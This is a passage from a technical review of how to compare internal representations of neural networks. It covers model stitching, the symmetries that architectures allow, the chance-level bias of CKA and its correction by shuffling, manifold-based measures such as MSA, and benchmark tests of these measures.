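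Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering, and found that accuracy fell as they made the clusters of noise more diffuse. Clusters are enough because ten class centres in a layer with hundreds of units are usually linearly independent, and a linear map can send ten linearly independent vectors to any ten vectors. It can therefore move the sender's clusters onto the receiver's in any order. A stitch trained on labels can thus connect the two networks that exchanged dogs and trucks, and could do so even if their triangles had different shapes.

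The stitched autoencoders offer better evidence, because their output has to resemble a particular input, not just look plausible. When Smith and colleagues connected an encoder trained on clothing to a decoder trained on digits, the combined model still turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits.

One proposed remedy is to require stitches in both directions, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* does. This would exclude pairs in which the sender contains everything the receiver needs and much more, but not pairs that rely on different cues to the same label. When the background colour of the images always agreed with the digit, Smith and colleagues could stitch a network that used colour to one that used shape in either direction, at least at some layers. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*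 (2025), such cases arise because standard stitching ignores which input changes have no effect on each network's answer. The colour network gives the same answer when the digit changes, and the shape network does so when the colour changes.

Another remedy is to train the stitch without labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) shows that stitches trained on the task can produce activations far from any the receiver normally gets, and can fail to identify corresponding layers in networks of the same design. It recommends fitting the stitch directly to the receiver's activations for the same inputs. If the fitted map is a rotation and the stitched network works on new inputs, the two layers must have similar distances, at least in the directions that affect the answer. Fitting the map on some classes and testing it on others would be a further check, because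 the stitch could not succeed by moving each cluster to a chosen place.

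## Does a network's function fix its geometry?

Two networks can compute the same outputs while the distances between their activation vectors differ. Suppose the next layer is linear, so the output is y = Wφ(x) for some weight matrix W. Multiply the activations by any invertible matrix D and replace W with WD⁻¹. The output stays the same, because

WD⁻¹Dφ(x) = Wφ(x).

An output unit that adds the two activations in the earlier two-unit layer gives 2, 1 and 3 for inputs A, B and C. Halving unit 1 and doubling unit 2 changed which input was closest to C, but the outputs stay the same if the output weights for the two units become 2 and ½.

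This change of basis is a problem for every measure that is invariant only to isometries and overall scale, including Procrustes distance, CKA and MSA. It turns the Jacobian J into DJ, so the pullback metric changes from JᵀJ to JᵀDᵀDJ. If D stretches some directions κ times as much as others, the MSA distance between the original and the transformed layer can be as large as 1 − 1/κ. In a layer of 512 units, an invertible map can send any set of 512 linearly independent vectors to any other such set, so we could choose the pullback metric of a two-dimensional manifold at 256 inputs, as long as the tangent vectors there are linearly independent in activation space.

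Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect on trained networks. Cain applied a matrix D to the last hidden layer of a small network trained on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and applied D⁻¹ to the classifier's weights. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they changed by 0.05.

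Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined. The average overlap was 72% in both networks, which means that inputs kept between 7.2 and 8.4 of their ten neighbours on average. Cain's conclusion that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed overstates the effect, because keeping nine of ten neighbours gives an overlap of only 9/11, or 82%. With a stronger distortion (κ = 20), the overlap on CIFAR-10 fell to 63%, and 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour.

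The algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same, and the number of lost neighbours depends on the D that Cain chose. The experiment therefore shows that a network's predictions don't determine these distances, but it doesn't show that training produces such differences.

One remedy Cain suggests is whitening the activations first. The whitened versions of φ and Dφ differ only by a rotation, so the choice of D no longer matters. However, the variances in the Digits network ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches its lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as its highest-variance one. Whitening followed by the best rotation also amounts to CCA, which fails on small samples for the reason given earlier.

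### Which changes of basis an architecture allows

Cain concludes that representations in general are defined only up to an invertible linear map. This is too broad, because most hidden layers end in an activation function applied to each unit separately. Multiplying the outputs of such a layer by D adds an extra linear step to the network. A network of the original design can have the activations Dφ only if the layer's own weights can produce them. For ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, this requires a matrix A with

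ReLU(Az) = D ReLU(z) for every z.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices satisfy this kind of condition for several activation functions. The ReLU case takes only a few steps:

1. Let z be −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The right side is zero, so column j of A has no negative entries.
2. Let z be 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Column j of D then equals column j of A, so D = A.
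3. Suppose one row of A has positive entries in two columns, j and k. Let z be 1 in position j, −t in position k and 0 elsewhere. For large t, that row gives zero on the left but a positive number on the right, which is a contradiction.

Each row therefore has exactly one positive entry, and since A is invertible, so does each column. This means A can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. It can halve unit 1 and double unit 2, for example, but it can't be the 37° rotation in the earlier table. Procrustes distance, CKA and MSA thus ignore rotations that a ReLU network can't undo. Their values also change under rescalings that the network can undo.

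Activation functions that level off allow fewer changes of basis that preserve the network's function. A sigmoid unit's output always lies between 0 and 1, so the units can be reordered but not rescaled. Tanh units can also change sign, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reorderings and sign changes are isometries, so no allowed change of basis can affect the pullback metric in networks like the 500-unit tanh networks used to test MSA.

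Godfrey and colleagues checked the ReLU result by transforming one layer of a trained image classifier, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell much less after random reorderings and rescalings than after random rotations.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, have a different kind of freedom. A transformer keeps a running vector for each piece of text, called the residual stream. Each block reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back. Before a block reads the vector x, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides x by its root-mean-square size, ‖x‖/√d. A rotation Q doesn't change ‖x‖, so

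RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x).

*SliceGPT* (2024) uses this property to rotate the residual stream without changing the output. It multiplies the weights that write to the stream by Q and the weights that read from it by Qᵀ. All blocks add to the same vector, so they must use the same Q. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next weight matrix can absorb these factors.

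Other linear maps cannot be undone after RMSNorm. To undo D, some matrix B would have to satisfy Dx/‖Dx‖ = Bx/‖x‖ for every x. Bx and Dx would then always point in the same direction, so B must be a multiple of D. Then ‖Dx‖ is a fixed multiple of ‖x‖, so D is a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform scaling. These are the transformations that CKA ignores, which makes it well suited to residual streams.

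LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates. This singles out the direction of the all-ones vector, so most rotations no longer commute with LayerNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) describes how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into neighbouring linear layers. Without this rewriting, adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to the residual stream doesn't change the output. Researchers should therefore subtract each vector's own mean before measuring distances. The usual centring for CKA doesn't do this, because it subtracts each unit's mean across inputs.

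Much more freedom remains inside an attention head, the part of a block that moves information between positions in the text. A standard head compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from another by taking their dot product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that a matching map of the keys can cancel any invertible map of the queries. The network's function therefore doesn't determine the distances among the queries alone.

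| Activations | Maps that the weights can undo | Can they change the geometry? |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a linear readout, with no activation function before it | Any invertible map | Yes |
| ReLU units | Reordering, positive rescaling of each unit | Yes |
| Sigmoid units | Reordering | No |
| Tanh units | Reordering, changes of sign | No |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Only its overall scale |
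| Queries in a standard attention head | Any invertible map | Yes |

*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) presents a method that learns weight changes that leave a network's output the same. The method recovered changes of basis in a small linear network and positive rescalings in a small ReLU network, which is consistent with parts of this table.

These maps explain only some of the differences between independently trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues stitched pairs of ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, allowing the stitch only to reorder and rescale channels. The stitched networks lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one layer, but networks stitched with any linear map lost almost nothing.

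### Equal function, different similarities

Two networks can compute the same function even when their activations differ by more than a change of basis. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every optimal solution for a network with two linear layers, ŷ = W₂W₁x. The hidden layer can recode the input directions that matter for the task in any invertible way. It can also respond to irrelevant directions if the second layer can cancel the effect.

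This leaves K, the table of dot products between the inputs' hidden activations, almost unconstrained. In one example, the network had to learn the positions of several items in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues found an optimal solution in which the items' hidden activations traced the shape of an elephant, so K had a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy.

Most of this freedom disappears if we also require small weights. Suppose the task is to multiply x₁ by 4 and leave x₂ unchanged, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. One solution copies the input in the first layer and multiplies in the second, so W₁ = I and W₂ = diag(4, 1). Another splits the multiplication evenly between the layers, with W₁ = W₂ = diag(2, 1). The squared weights add up to 19 in the first solution and 10 in the second, which is the minimum. The two solutions compute the same function, but their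 hidden pullback metrics are I and diag(4, 1), so the MSA distance between them is 0.5.

The function does fix the geometry for solutions with the smallest total squared weights. Braun and colleagues proved that these solutions all have the same K. The solutions' hidden layers differ only by rotations and reflections, so their Procrustes distance is 0 and their CKA is 1. The hidden layer's pullback metric is the matrix square root of the output's pullback metric. In the example, these are diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1).

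But the result depends on which quantity is minimised. Braun and colleagues also studied solutions that minimise the squared activations plus the squared weights of the second layer. These solutions also have a unique K, which is the square root of the table of dot products between the network's outputs. In the hierarchy task, this K reflected only the hierarchy, whereas the K for minimum weights also reflected similarities between the inputs. The two are the same when the inputs are white, as in the example above. When the inputs aren't white, two networks with the same function can get an imperfect similarity score even if each has the unique K for the quantity it minimises.

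Braun and colleagues also asked which practical advantages would favour these solutions. Noise in the inputs adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the overall function and not on how the layers divide the work. Accuracy on new data depends only on the function too. Noise in the weights is different. The activations multiply any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so the expected loss contains the term

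‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X holds the inputs as columns. (This assumes suitably scaled noise in each layer.) Minimising this term selects the solutions with small activations and small second-layer weights. Robustness to errors in the weights can therefore give networks a common geometry, while robustness to noisy inputs cannot.

For nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues relied on examples. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. Preserving the predicted classes is a weaker condition than preserving the whole function, since the class probabilities could change.

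They also altered networks in ways that preserve the function exactly. One way is to add units that the next layer ignores. If the added units have Jacobian N, the pullback metric changes from G to G + NᵀN, so it can change a great deal even in a tanh network. Another way is to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, which has the same effect on G as multiplying the original unit by √2. As in the linear case, the altered networks were more sensitive to noise in their weights.

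### What training and noise select

Training doesn't pick solutions at random, so the existence of elephant-shaped activations doesn't make them likely. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, removes the rescaling freedom of ReLU units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes their contribution to the penalty to

c²‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖²/c².

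This has a single minimum, where the incoming and outgoing weights have the same size. Weight decay also shrinks the incoming weights of ignored units towards zero.

Training can have a similar effect without a penalty. Since the loss is the same for every c, gradient descent with very small steps keeps ‖w_in‖² − ‖w_out‖² constant. Weights that start near zero therefore stay close to balanced, while large initial weights keep any imbalance they started with. This fits the earlier comparison of rich and lazy networks, in which lazy networks kept much of the geometry their random initial weights gave them. The ReLU network that Braun and colleagues trained from small weights also had a K that reflected the digit classes.

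*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion for a solvable model, a deep linear network embedded in a larger one. Trained networks align perfectly in this model, which the paper attributes to training's tendency to maximise entropy. But selection isn't always this strong in practice. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of recurrent networks and found that networks with equal performance can have very different internal solutions.

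Noise in the activations also makes lengths meaningful. If every unit has noise of the same size, the distance between two activation vectors determines how reliably a later layer can tell them apart. Halving one unit's activations halves its signal-to-noise ratio, and larger outgoing weights can't restore that ratio because they amplify the noise equally. A change of basis then affects what the network can compute. This argument is strong for brain recordings and networks trained with noise, but weaker for an ordinary trained network, whose activations are exact apart from rounding.

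### Measuring lengths at the output

A third way to remove the freedom is to measure lengths at the output. With a linear readout W, the pullback metric from the output is JᵀWᵀWJ. A change of basis turns W into WD⁻¹ and J into DJ, so WJ and the metric stay the same. The same argument works for nonlinear later layers, with their Jacobian in place of W.

A limitation of this metric is that it depends only on the network's function. Two networks with identical outputs have the same output metric at every input, even if their hidden layers differ. For example, the metric could not distinguish a network that computes XOR in one hidden layer from one that uses two, if their outputs agreed exactly. It therefore measures something different from MSA.

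For generative models, the output may be what the researcher cares about. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, studied what the distribution of the data can determine about a model's latent codes, the inputs to its decoder. The coordinates are not determined, because we can bend the latent space in any smooth, invertible way and adjust the decoder to match. Suppose that two decoders, f_a and f_b, produce the same manifold of data, and let T be the map that takes each code in the first model to the code for the same data point in the second. Then f_a(z) = f_b(T(z)), and the chain rule gives

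J_aᵀJ_a = J_Tᵀ(J_bᵀJ_b)J_T.

The two metrics are the same metric in different coordinates, so T is an isometry and preserves geodesic distances, angles, volumes and curvature. It need not preserve straight-line distances between codes. Syrota and colleagues show that these distances can match distances along the data manifold only if that manifold is flat. The proof also requires smooth, one-to-one decoders whose Jacobians have full rank.

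To test this, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They used a model with two-dimensional codes for three classes of MNIST digits, and one with 64-dimensional codes for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In both cases, geodesic distances varied less across seeds, relative to their averages, than straight-line distances. The difference was clear, with t-statistics of −8.64 and −22.33. The paper reports p-values of 1.00 because its null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less. The CelebA decoder was not guaranteed to be one-to-one, so the method can still help when that assumption may fail.

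Like the output-based geodesic distances described earlier, this stability provides little evidence about whether the models learned the same features. The result also depends on how we measure distances between data points. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that most data come with units that make the choice easier. This argument is less convincing for images, where shifting an object by a few pixels can change many pixel values.

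### Nearly equal outputs

Networks trained separately never have exactly the same outputs, so it matters whether nearly equal outputs imply similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this question for models that assign probabilities to labels by

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

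where the sum runs over all labels y′. The embedding f(x) is the last hidden layer's activation vector for input x, and the unembedding g(y) is a vector of weights for label y. Many classifiers have this form, as do language models that predict the next word.

Earlier work had settled the case of exactly equal probabilities. Choose a reference label y₀. The difference log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If a second model, with embeddings f′ and unembeddings g′, has the same probabilities, it has the same differences. With M-dimensional embeddings, taking M suitable labels gives M linear equations,

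Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x),

where the columns of L are the vectors g(y) − g(y₀), and L′ is the same for the second model. If L and L′ are invertible, f(x) is an invertible linear map of f′(x). The function thus fixes the last hidden layer up to a change of basis. This requires more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next words and an embedding dimension in the thousands or below, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 units doesn't qualify.

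Nielsen and colleagues proved that this conclusion can fail badly when the probabilities are only nearly equal. They compared models using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p′) over labels drawn from p. In their counterexample, each label has a cluster of embeddings, and the clusters lie around a circle. The second model has the same clusters in a different order, so no linear map sends one set of embeddings to the other. Lengthening all the unembeddings makes both models more confident in the same label. The other labels become so unlikely that they barely affect the KL divergence, even though their relative probabilities depend on the order of the clusters.

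| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation between embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The correlation is the average from CCA, which would be 1 if a linear map related the embeddings. Two models can therefore make almost identical predictions with almost no linear relation between their last hidden layers. In the same construction, both models can come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on the training data.

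To get a positive result, Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance between output distributions. It compares the rescaled log-probabilities of labels, using the variance of the differences across inputs and across labels. Unlikely labels then count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The dissimilarity lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0007 for 768.

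The dissimilarity in the theorem also doesn't depend on lengths and angles among the embeddings. It compares products such as Lᵀf(x), which are differences between log-probabilities, so we could calculate it from the outputs alone. This is a reasonable way to ignore changes of basis, but it means we can't use the theorem to show that two networks are similar by Procrustes, CKA or MSA.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings, trained on CIFAR-10. In one network, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55, so similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. The comparison doesn't show that networks with similar outputs can have different representations, because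 the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, higher than any value in the table above. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten clusters, so their order around the circle matters more than it would in a wider layer.

In another experiment, the researchers trained 20 networks at each of several widths to classify points on a plane. Wider networks had output distributions that were closer to each other by the stricter distance, and their representations were more similar. The bound held for these networks, but for CIFAR-10 it was too loose to be informative.

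### Agreement between individual units

Research on privileged axes suggests that rotation-invariant measures ignore too much, whereas the objections so far are that they ignore too little. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether the responses of individual units agree across systems. They found consistent axes between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. A rotation would destroy this agreement without changing the Procrustes distance or CKA score. According to Khosla and colleagues, measures of axis alignment also distinguish between models of the brain that score about equally on standard measures.

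The likely cause is the activation function, since it acts on each unit separately. Godfrey and colleagues tested a related prediction by counting how many units of an image classifier responded to a recognisable concept. Randomly rotating the activations reduced this number in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in one without the ReLU at the end of each block. The number rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point.

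Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that a linear match between two networks can force their individual units to match. They assume that an affine map, a linear map plus a shift, relates the two networks' values just before an activation function, and that another affine map relates their values at the next layer. A ReLU unit switches on at some boundary among the inputs, and the next layer's response changes slope there. An affine map can't remove or move this change in slope, so the other network must have a unit that switches on at the same boundary. Every unit that has a real nonlinear effect on the next layer therefore has a counterpart in the other network, up to scale. If the task requires at least 300 such units in a layer of 512, then at least 300 of the 512 units, or about 59%, must match.

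A second theorem shows that if an affine map relates the final layers of two networks without redundant units, their units match in the earlier layers too, for all but a negligible set of weights. This is compatible with the freedom that Braun and colleagues found because the assumptions differ. Linear layers have no kinks, and the condition on redundancy rules out ignored and duplicated units. For ReLU units, the theorem still allows rescaling, so the function fixes the units but not the distances. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the scale has to match as well, so networks without redundant units would also share a pullback metric.

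Trained networks don't meet these conditions closely enough for the theorems to answer this question. They usually have more units than they need. In the four ImageNet networks that Li and colleagues compared, some first-layer units had no close counterpart. Godfrey and colleagues found that reordering and rescaling their units wasn't enough to fit CIFAR-10 networks together. Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions of the theorems, but these depend on constants that Yamins and Nayebi don't estimate for real networks.

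Redundant units affect some measures more than others. Yamins and Nayebi point out that a linear fit can adjust its weights to compensate for extra copies of a unit, whereas RSA and CKA count every copy. Two networks with the same set of features can therefore have a low CKA if they duplicate different ones.

Yamins and Nayebi find that transformers have privileged axes among the hidden units inside each block, where an activation function acts on each unit, but not in the residual stream. A comparison that ignores rotations is therefore appropriate for residual streams, but for the hidden units it discards information that matching units one-to-one would keep.

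## Sampling error, chance levels and tests of the measures

A similarity score depends on sample size and layer width as well as on the networks. Two wide, unrelated layers can have a CKA of 0.8, so a raw score means little until we know what score unrelated layers would have.

### Scores for unrelated layers

Let all the activations of two layers be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Both layers have width d and receive n inputs. A diagonal entry of K = XXᵀ is the squared length of an activation vector, which is about d. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated vectors, with mean 0 and mean square d, and there are nearly n² of these. The same is true of L = YYᵀ, and in tr(KL) the off-diagonal products cancel on average. So

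tr(KL) ≈ nd² and ‖K‖‖L‖ ≈ nd² + n²d,

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d/(n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers have a CKA of about 0.5 if they have 1,024 units and 0.8 if they have 4,096. Lowering the CKA of the 4,096-unit layers to 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. The whole score comes from the diagonals of the layers' similarity matrices, because every input is similar to itself in both layers.

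The bias also affects related layers. If two layers would have a CKA of c with unlimited inputs, the same calculation gives (d + cn)/(d + n) for n inputs. With 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 becomes 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for unrelated layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that for a fixed number of inputs, the CKA between layers with a partly shared signal tends to 1 as the layers become wider, however weak that signal is.

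In real layers a few directions usually have much more variance than the rest, which makes the bias smaller. The formula then uses the participation ratio of the variances λᵢ, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², in place of the width d, so the bias can't be calculated from the architecture alone. A layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 50 has a chance level of about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs.

Other measures have different chance levels. The Procrustes cosine, which adds up singular values without squaring them, has a chance level of about 0.85√(d/n) when there are many more inputs (n) than units (d). With 100 units and 10,000 inputs, this is 0.085, compared with 0.01 for CKA. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the average correlation from CCA peaked when the width was close to the number of inputs. RSA with rank correlation stayed near zero, since it uses only distances between different inputs.

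Mutual k-nearest neighbours is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. If the representations are unrelated, each neighbour in the first has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among the k neighbours in the second, where n is the number of inputs, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10, this is about 1% with 1,024 inputs and about 10% with 100, regardless of the representations' width.

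### Picking the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Even if the networks are unrelated, the highest score rises with the number of pairs. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and the largest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. For two 32-layer networks, with 1,024 pairs, it is about 3.2. Scores for neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

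Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two biases add up. Raw CKA can therefore rise with model size even if the models are not becoming more alike.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases by measuring the chance level directly. They shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that each input in the first network is paired with a random input in the second, and compute the score again. Shuffling destroys the correspondence between the layers without changing the geometry of either.

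After B shuffles, they pool the B scores with the observed score s and sort all B + 1 values. For a significance level α, the threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(B + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is the 191st smallest of 201 values. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

The calibrated score is 0 for any similarity below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. In the example above, s is 0.85 and τ is very close to 0.80, so the score is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which is the true CKA.

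If the reported result is a maximum over layers, the shuffled scores must be maxima too. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to every layer of the second network, and the highest score over all pairs of layers is added to the pool of shuffled scores. In simulations with unrelated layers, this calibration kept the maximum from growing with depth, whereas calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not.

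The procedure is fast for CKA because shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of L. With 200 shuffles, it took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. Procrustes distance takes much longer because it needs a new singular value decomposition for each shuffle.

Debiased CKA, an older correction, sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and adjusts for the centring, which removes the terms that produced d/(n + d). Gröger and colleagues found that it agrees closely with calibrated CKA for a single pair of layers. But the formula is specific to CKA and does not correct for choosing the best-matching pair. When they compared vision and language models by their best-matching layers, debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 with the language model's capability. Calibrating the maximum reduced the correlation to −0.01.

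A positive calibrated score shows only that the layers have more in common than unrelated layers would. Even two untrained networks can score above the shuffled baseline when they receive the same photographs, because both can give similar activations to photographs with similar pixels. To find out what training contributed, researchers need to either compare the score with scores from untrained networks or regress the similarities among the raw inputs out of both tables.

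Unrestricted shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the sample contains several frames from each of a few films, the shuffles have to keep each film's frames together. Shuffling photographs only within their class would keep the agreement between class clusters in the baseline, so the calibrated score would measure whether the geometry matches within classes. This is probably the more informative test for trained classifiers, because their class clusters alone can make two networks look compatible.

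### Changing CKA without changing the function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can change a great deal while a network's behaviour stays nearly the same. In one demonstration, they took two identical sets of activations and moved one input's vector in one of the sets. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as separable (recounted in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues).

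This happens because CKA weights directions by their variance. If one vector moves a distance t, its diagonal entry in L grows like t², and for large t this entry outweighs the rest of the table. CKA then tends to Kᵢᵢ/‖K‖, the share of the original table that comes from that input alone. For 1,000 inputs and 100 independent units of equal variance, this limit is about 0.01. Moving the vector by 10 times the typical length lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.7, and moving it by 30 times that length lowers CKA to about 0.12.

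Calibration makes this worse. Once the outlier dominates L, every shuffle gives roughly the same score as the true pairing, so the calibrated score is close to zero even though the other 999 inputs have identical activations. Rank-based measures are much more robust. The outlier loses its own neighbours and drops out of the neighbour lists of about k other inputs, which typically lowers the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score by no more than about 2/n, or 0.002.

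Davari and colleagues also altered several layers of a network so that the CKA scores between them matched values chosen in advance, again with almost no effect on the network's function. This is a problem for the common practice of plotting CKA between all pairs of layers and inferring the network's structure from the pattern. The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such cases, but researchers can check for the simplest one by removing the inputs with the longest centred activation vectors and recomputing CKA.

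Later work looked for scores with a clearer link to function. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* computes CKA on altered images that give the first network the same activations as the originals. If the second network is also insensitive to these changes, CKA should stay high. The paper compares these scores with the accuracy of stitched networks on CIFAR-10 and 100 classes of ImageNet, and finds that the two can differ considerably.

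### What manifold methods need

MSA avoids the width bias if the networks' derivatives are available. The spectral ratio at each input is then exact, and the score is a simple average of numbers between 0 and 1. With 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, its standard error is at most 0.016, however wide the layers are. For a manifold with two coordinates, the calculation needs only two directional derivatives per input. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino report computing times similar to those of other methods.

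Fitting a smooth model to brain recordings is difficult because it usually requires densely sampled inputs, whereas CKA and RSA still work when the inputs are far apart.

The researcher must also know the input manifold or choose a slice of it, such as the blends of three photographs used for ResNet18. The Jacobian must have full rank, so the researcher cannot use every pixel as a coordinate when a layer has fewer units than the image has pixel values.

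Text poses a more basic problem because words are discrete, so the derivative with respect to the input doesn't exist. The interpolated prompts used for Stable Diffusion XL avoid this problem, but most of them don't correspond to any actual text, so the measured geometry may differ from that of real text.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino give an explicit bound on the error for fitted models. Suppose the fitted Jacobians are wrong by at most ε, measured as the largest error in the length of any unit step. At each input, the error in the spectral ratio distance is then at most the sum, over the two networks, of 2ε divided by the smallest factor by which that network stretches any direction. The error in MSA is at most the average of this bound over the manifold.

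The bound is useful when both networks stretch all directions by similar amounts. If the smallest stretch factor is 1 in both, an error of ε = 0.01 in the Jacobians changes MSA by at most 0.04. But if both networks shrink an irrelevant variable to 1/100 of its length, the bound for the same ε is 4, which is uninformative because MSA can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing MSA to within 0.05 in that case would require ε to be no more than 0.000125.

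The estimate itself can lose accuracy, so the problem is not just a weakness of the proof. An error of 0.01 can double the estimated length of the shrunken variable from 0.01 to 0.02, which makes the spectral ratio distance between a network and its own fitted model 0.5. Because task-trained networks often compress irrelevant variables, MSA may be least reliable in recordings where the computation is clearest. A simple check is to fit the model separately to two halves of the data and compute MSA between the fits, which should be near zero. The circle of radius zero was a similar check for the holonomy estimator.

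MSA also needs a baseline, for a different reason from CKA. On a two-dimensional manifold, two linear layers of 500 units with unrelated random weights have an MSA similarity of about 0.92. Random weights stretch all directions by nearly the same amount, so both pullback metrics are close to multiples of the identity. Both layers preserve the geometry of the inputs, so this high similarity is not a sampling error. A similarity of 0.9 between trained networks could therefore mean that neither network warps the inputs, and only a comparison with untrained networks would reveal this.

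### Tests with known answers

A measure with a correct chance level can still miss the differences that matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed scoring measures by how well they agree with differences in function, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on layers from several copies of the language model BERT. Probe accuracy varied strongly with depth and only weakly with the random seed, so a good distance should do the same. They scored each measure by the rank correlation between its distances and the differences in probe accuracy. On both of their language probing tasks, a weighted version of CCA scored lower than CKA and Procrustes distance.

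*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to a benchmark with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in the networks' predictions, using ten networks that differ only in their random seed. Three tests use groups of five networks, with each group trained in a deliberately different way, and check whether networks from the same group get higher similarity scores than networks from different groups. The last test uses the layers of a single network.

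The table shows results for ResNet18 on 100 classes of ImageNet. Jaccard is the measure of neighbour overlap that Cain used, and IMD is the heat-trace distance of Tsitsulin and colleagues.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match differences in accuracy | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.17 |
| Match differences in predicted probabilities | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Separate networks by the share of random labels in training | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
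| Separate networks by their reliance on a planted shortcut | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Separate networks by the amount of image alteration in training | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Give distant layers lower similarity | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three are areas under a precision–recall curve, which equal 1 if the measure separates the groups perfectly. Their chance level is the share of pairs that come from the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five networks and 0.17 for five such groups.

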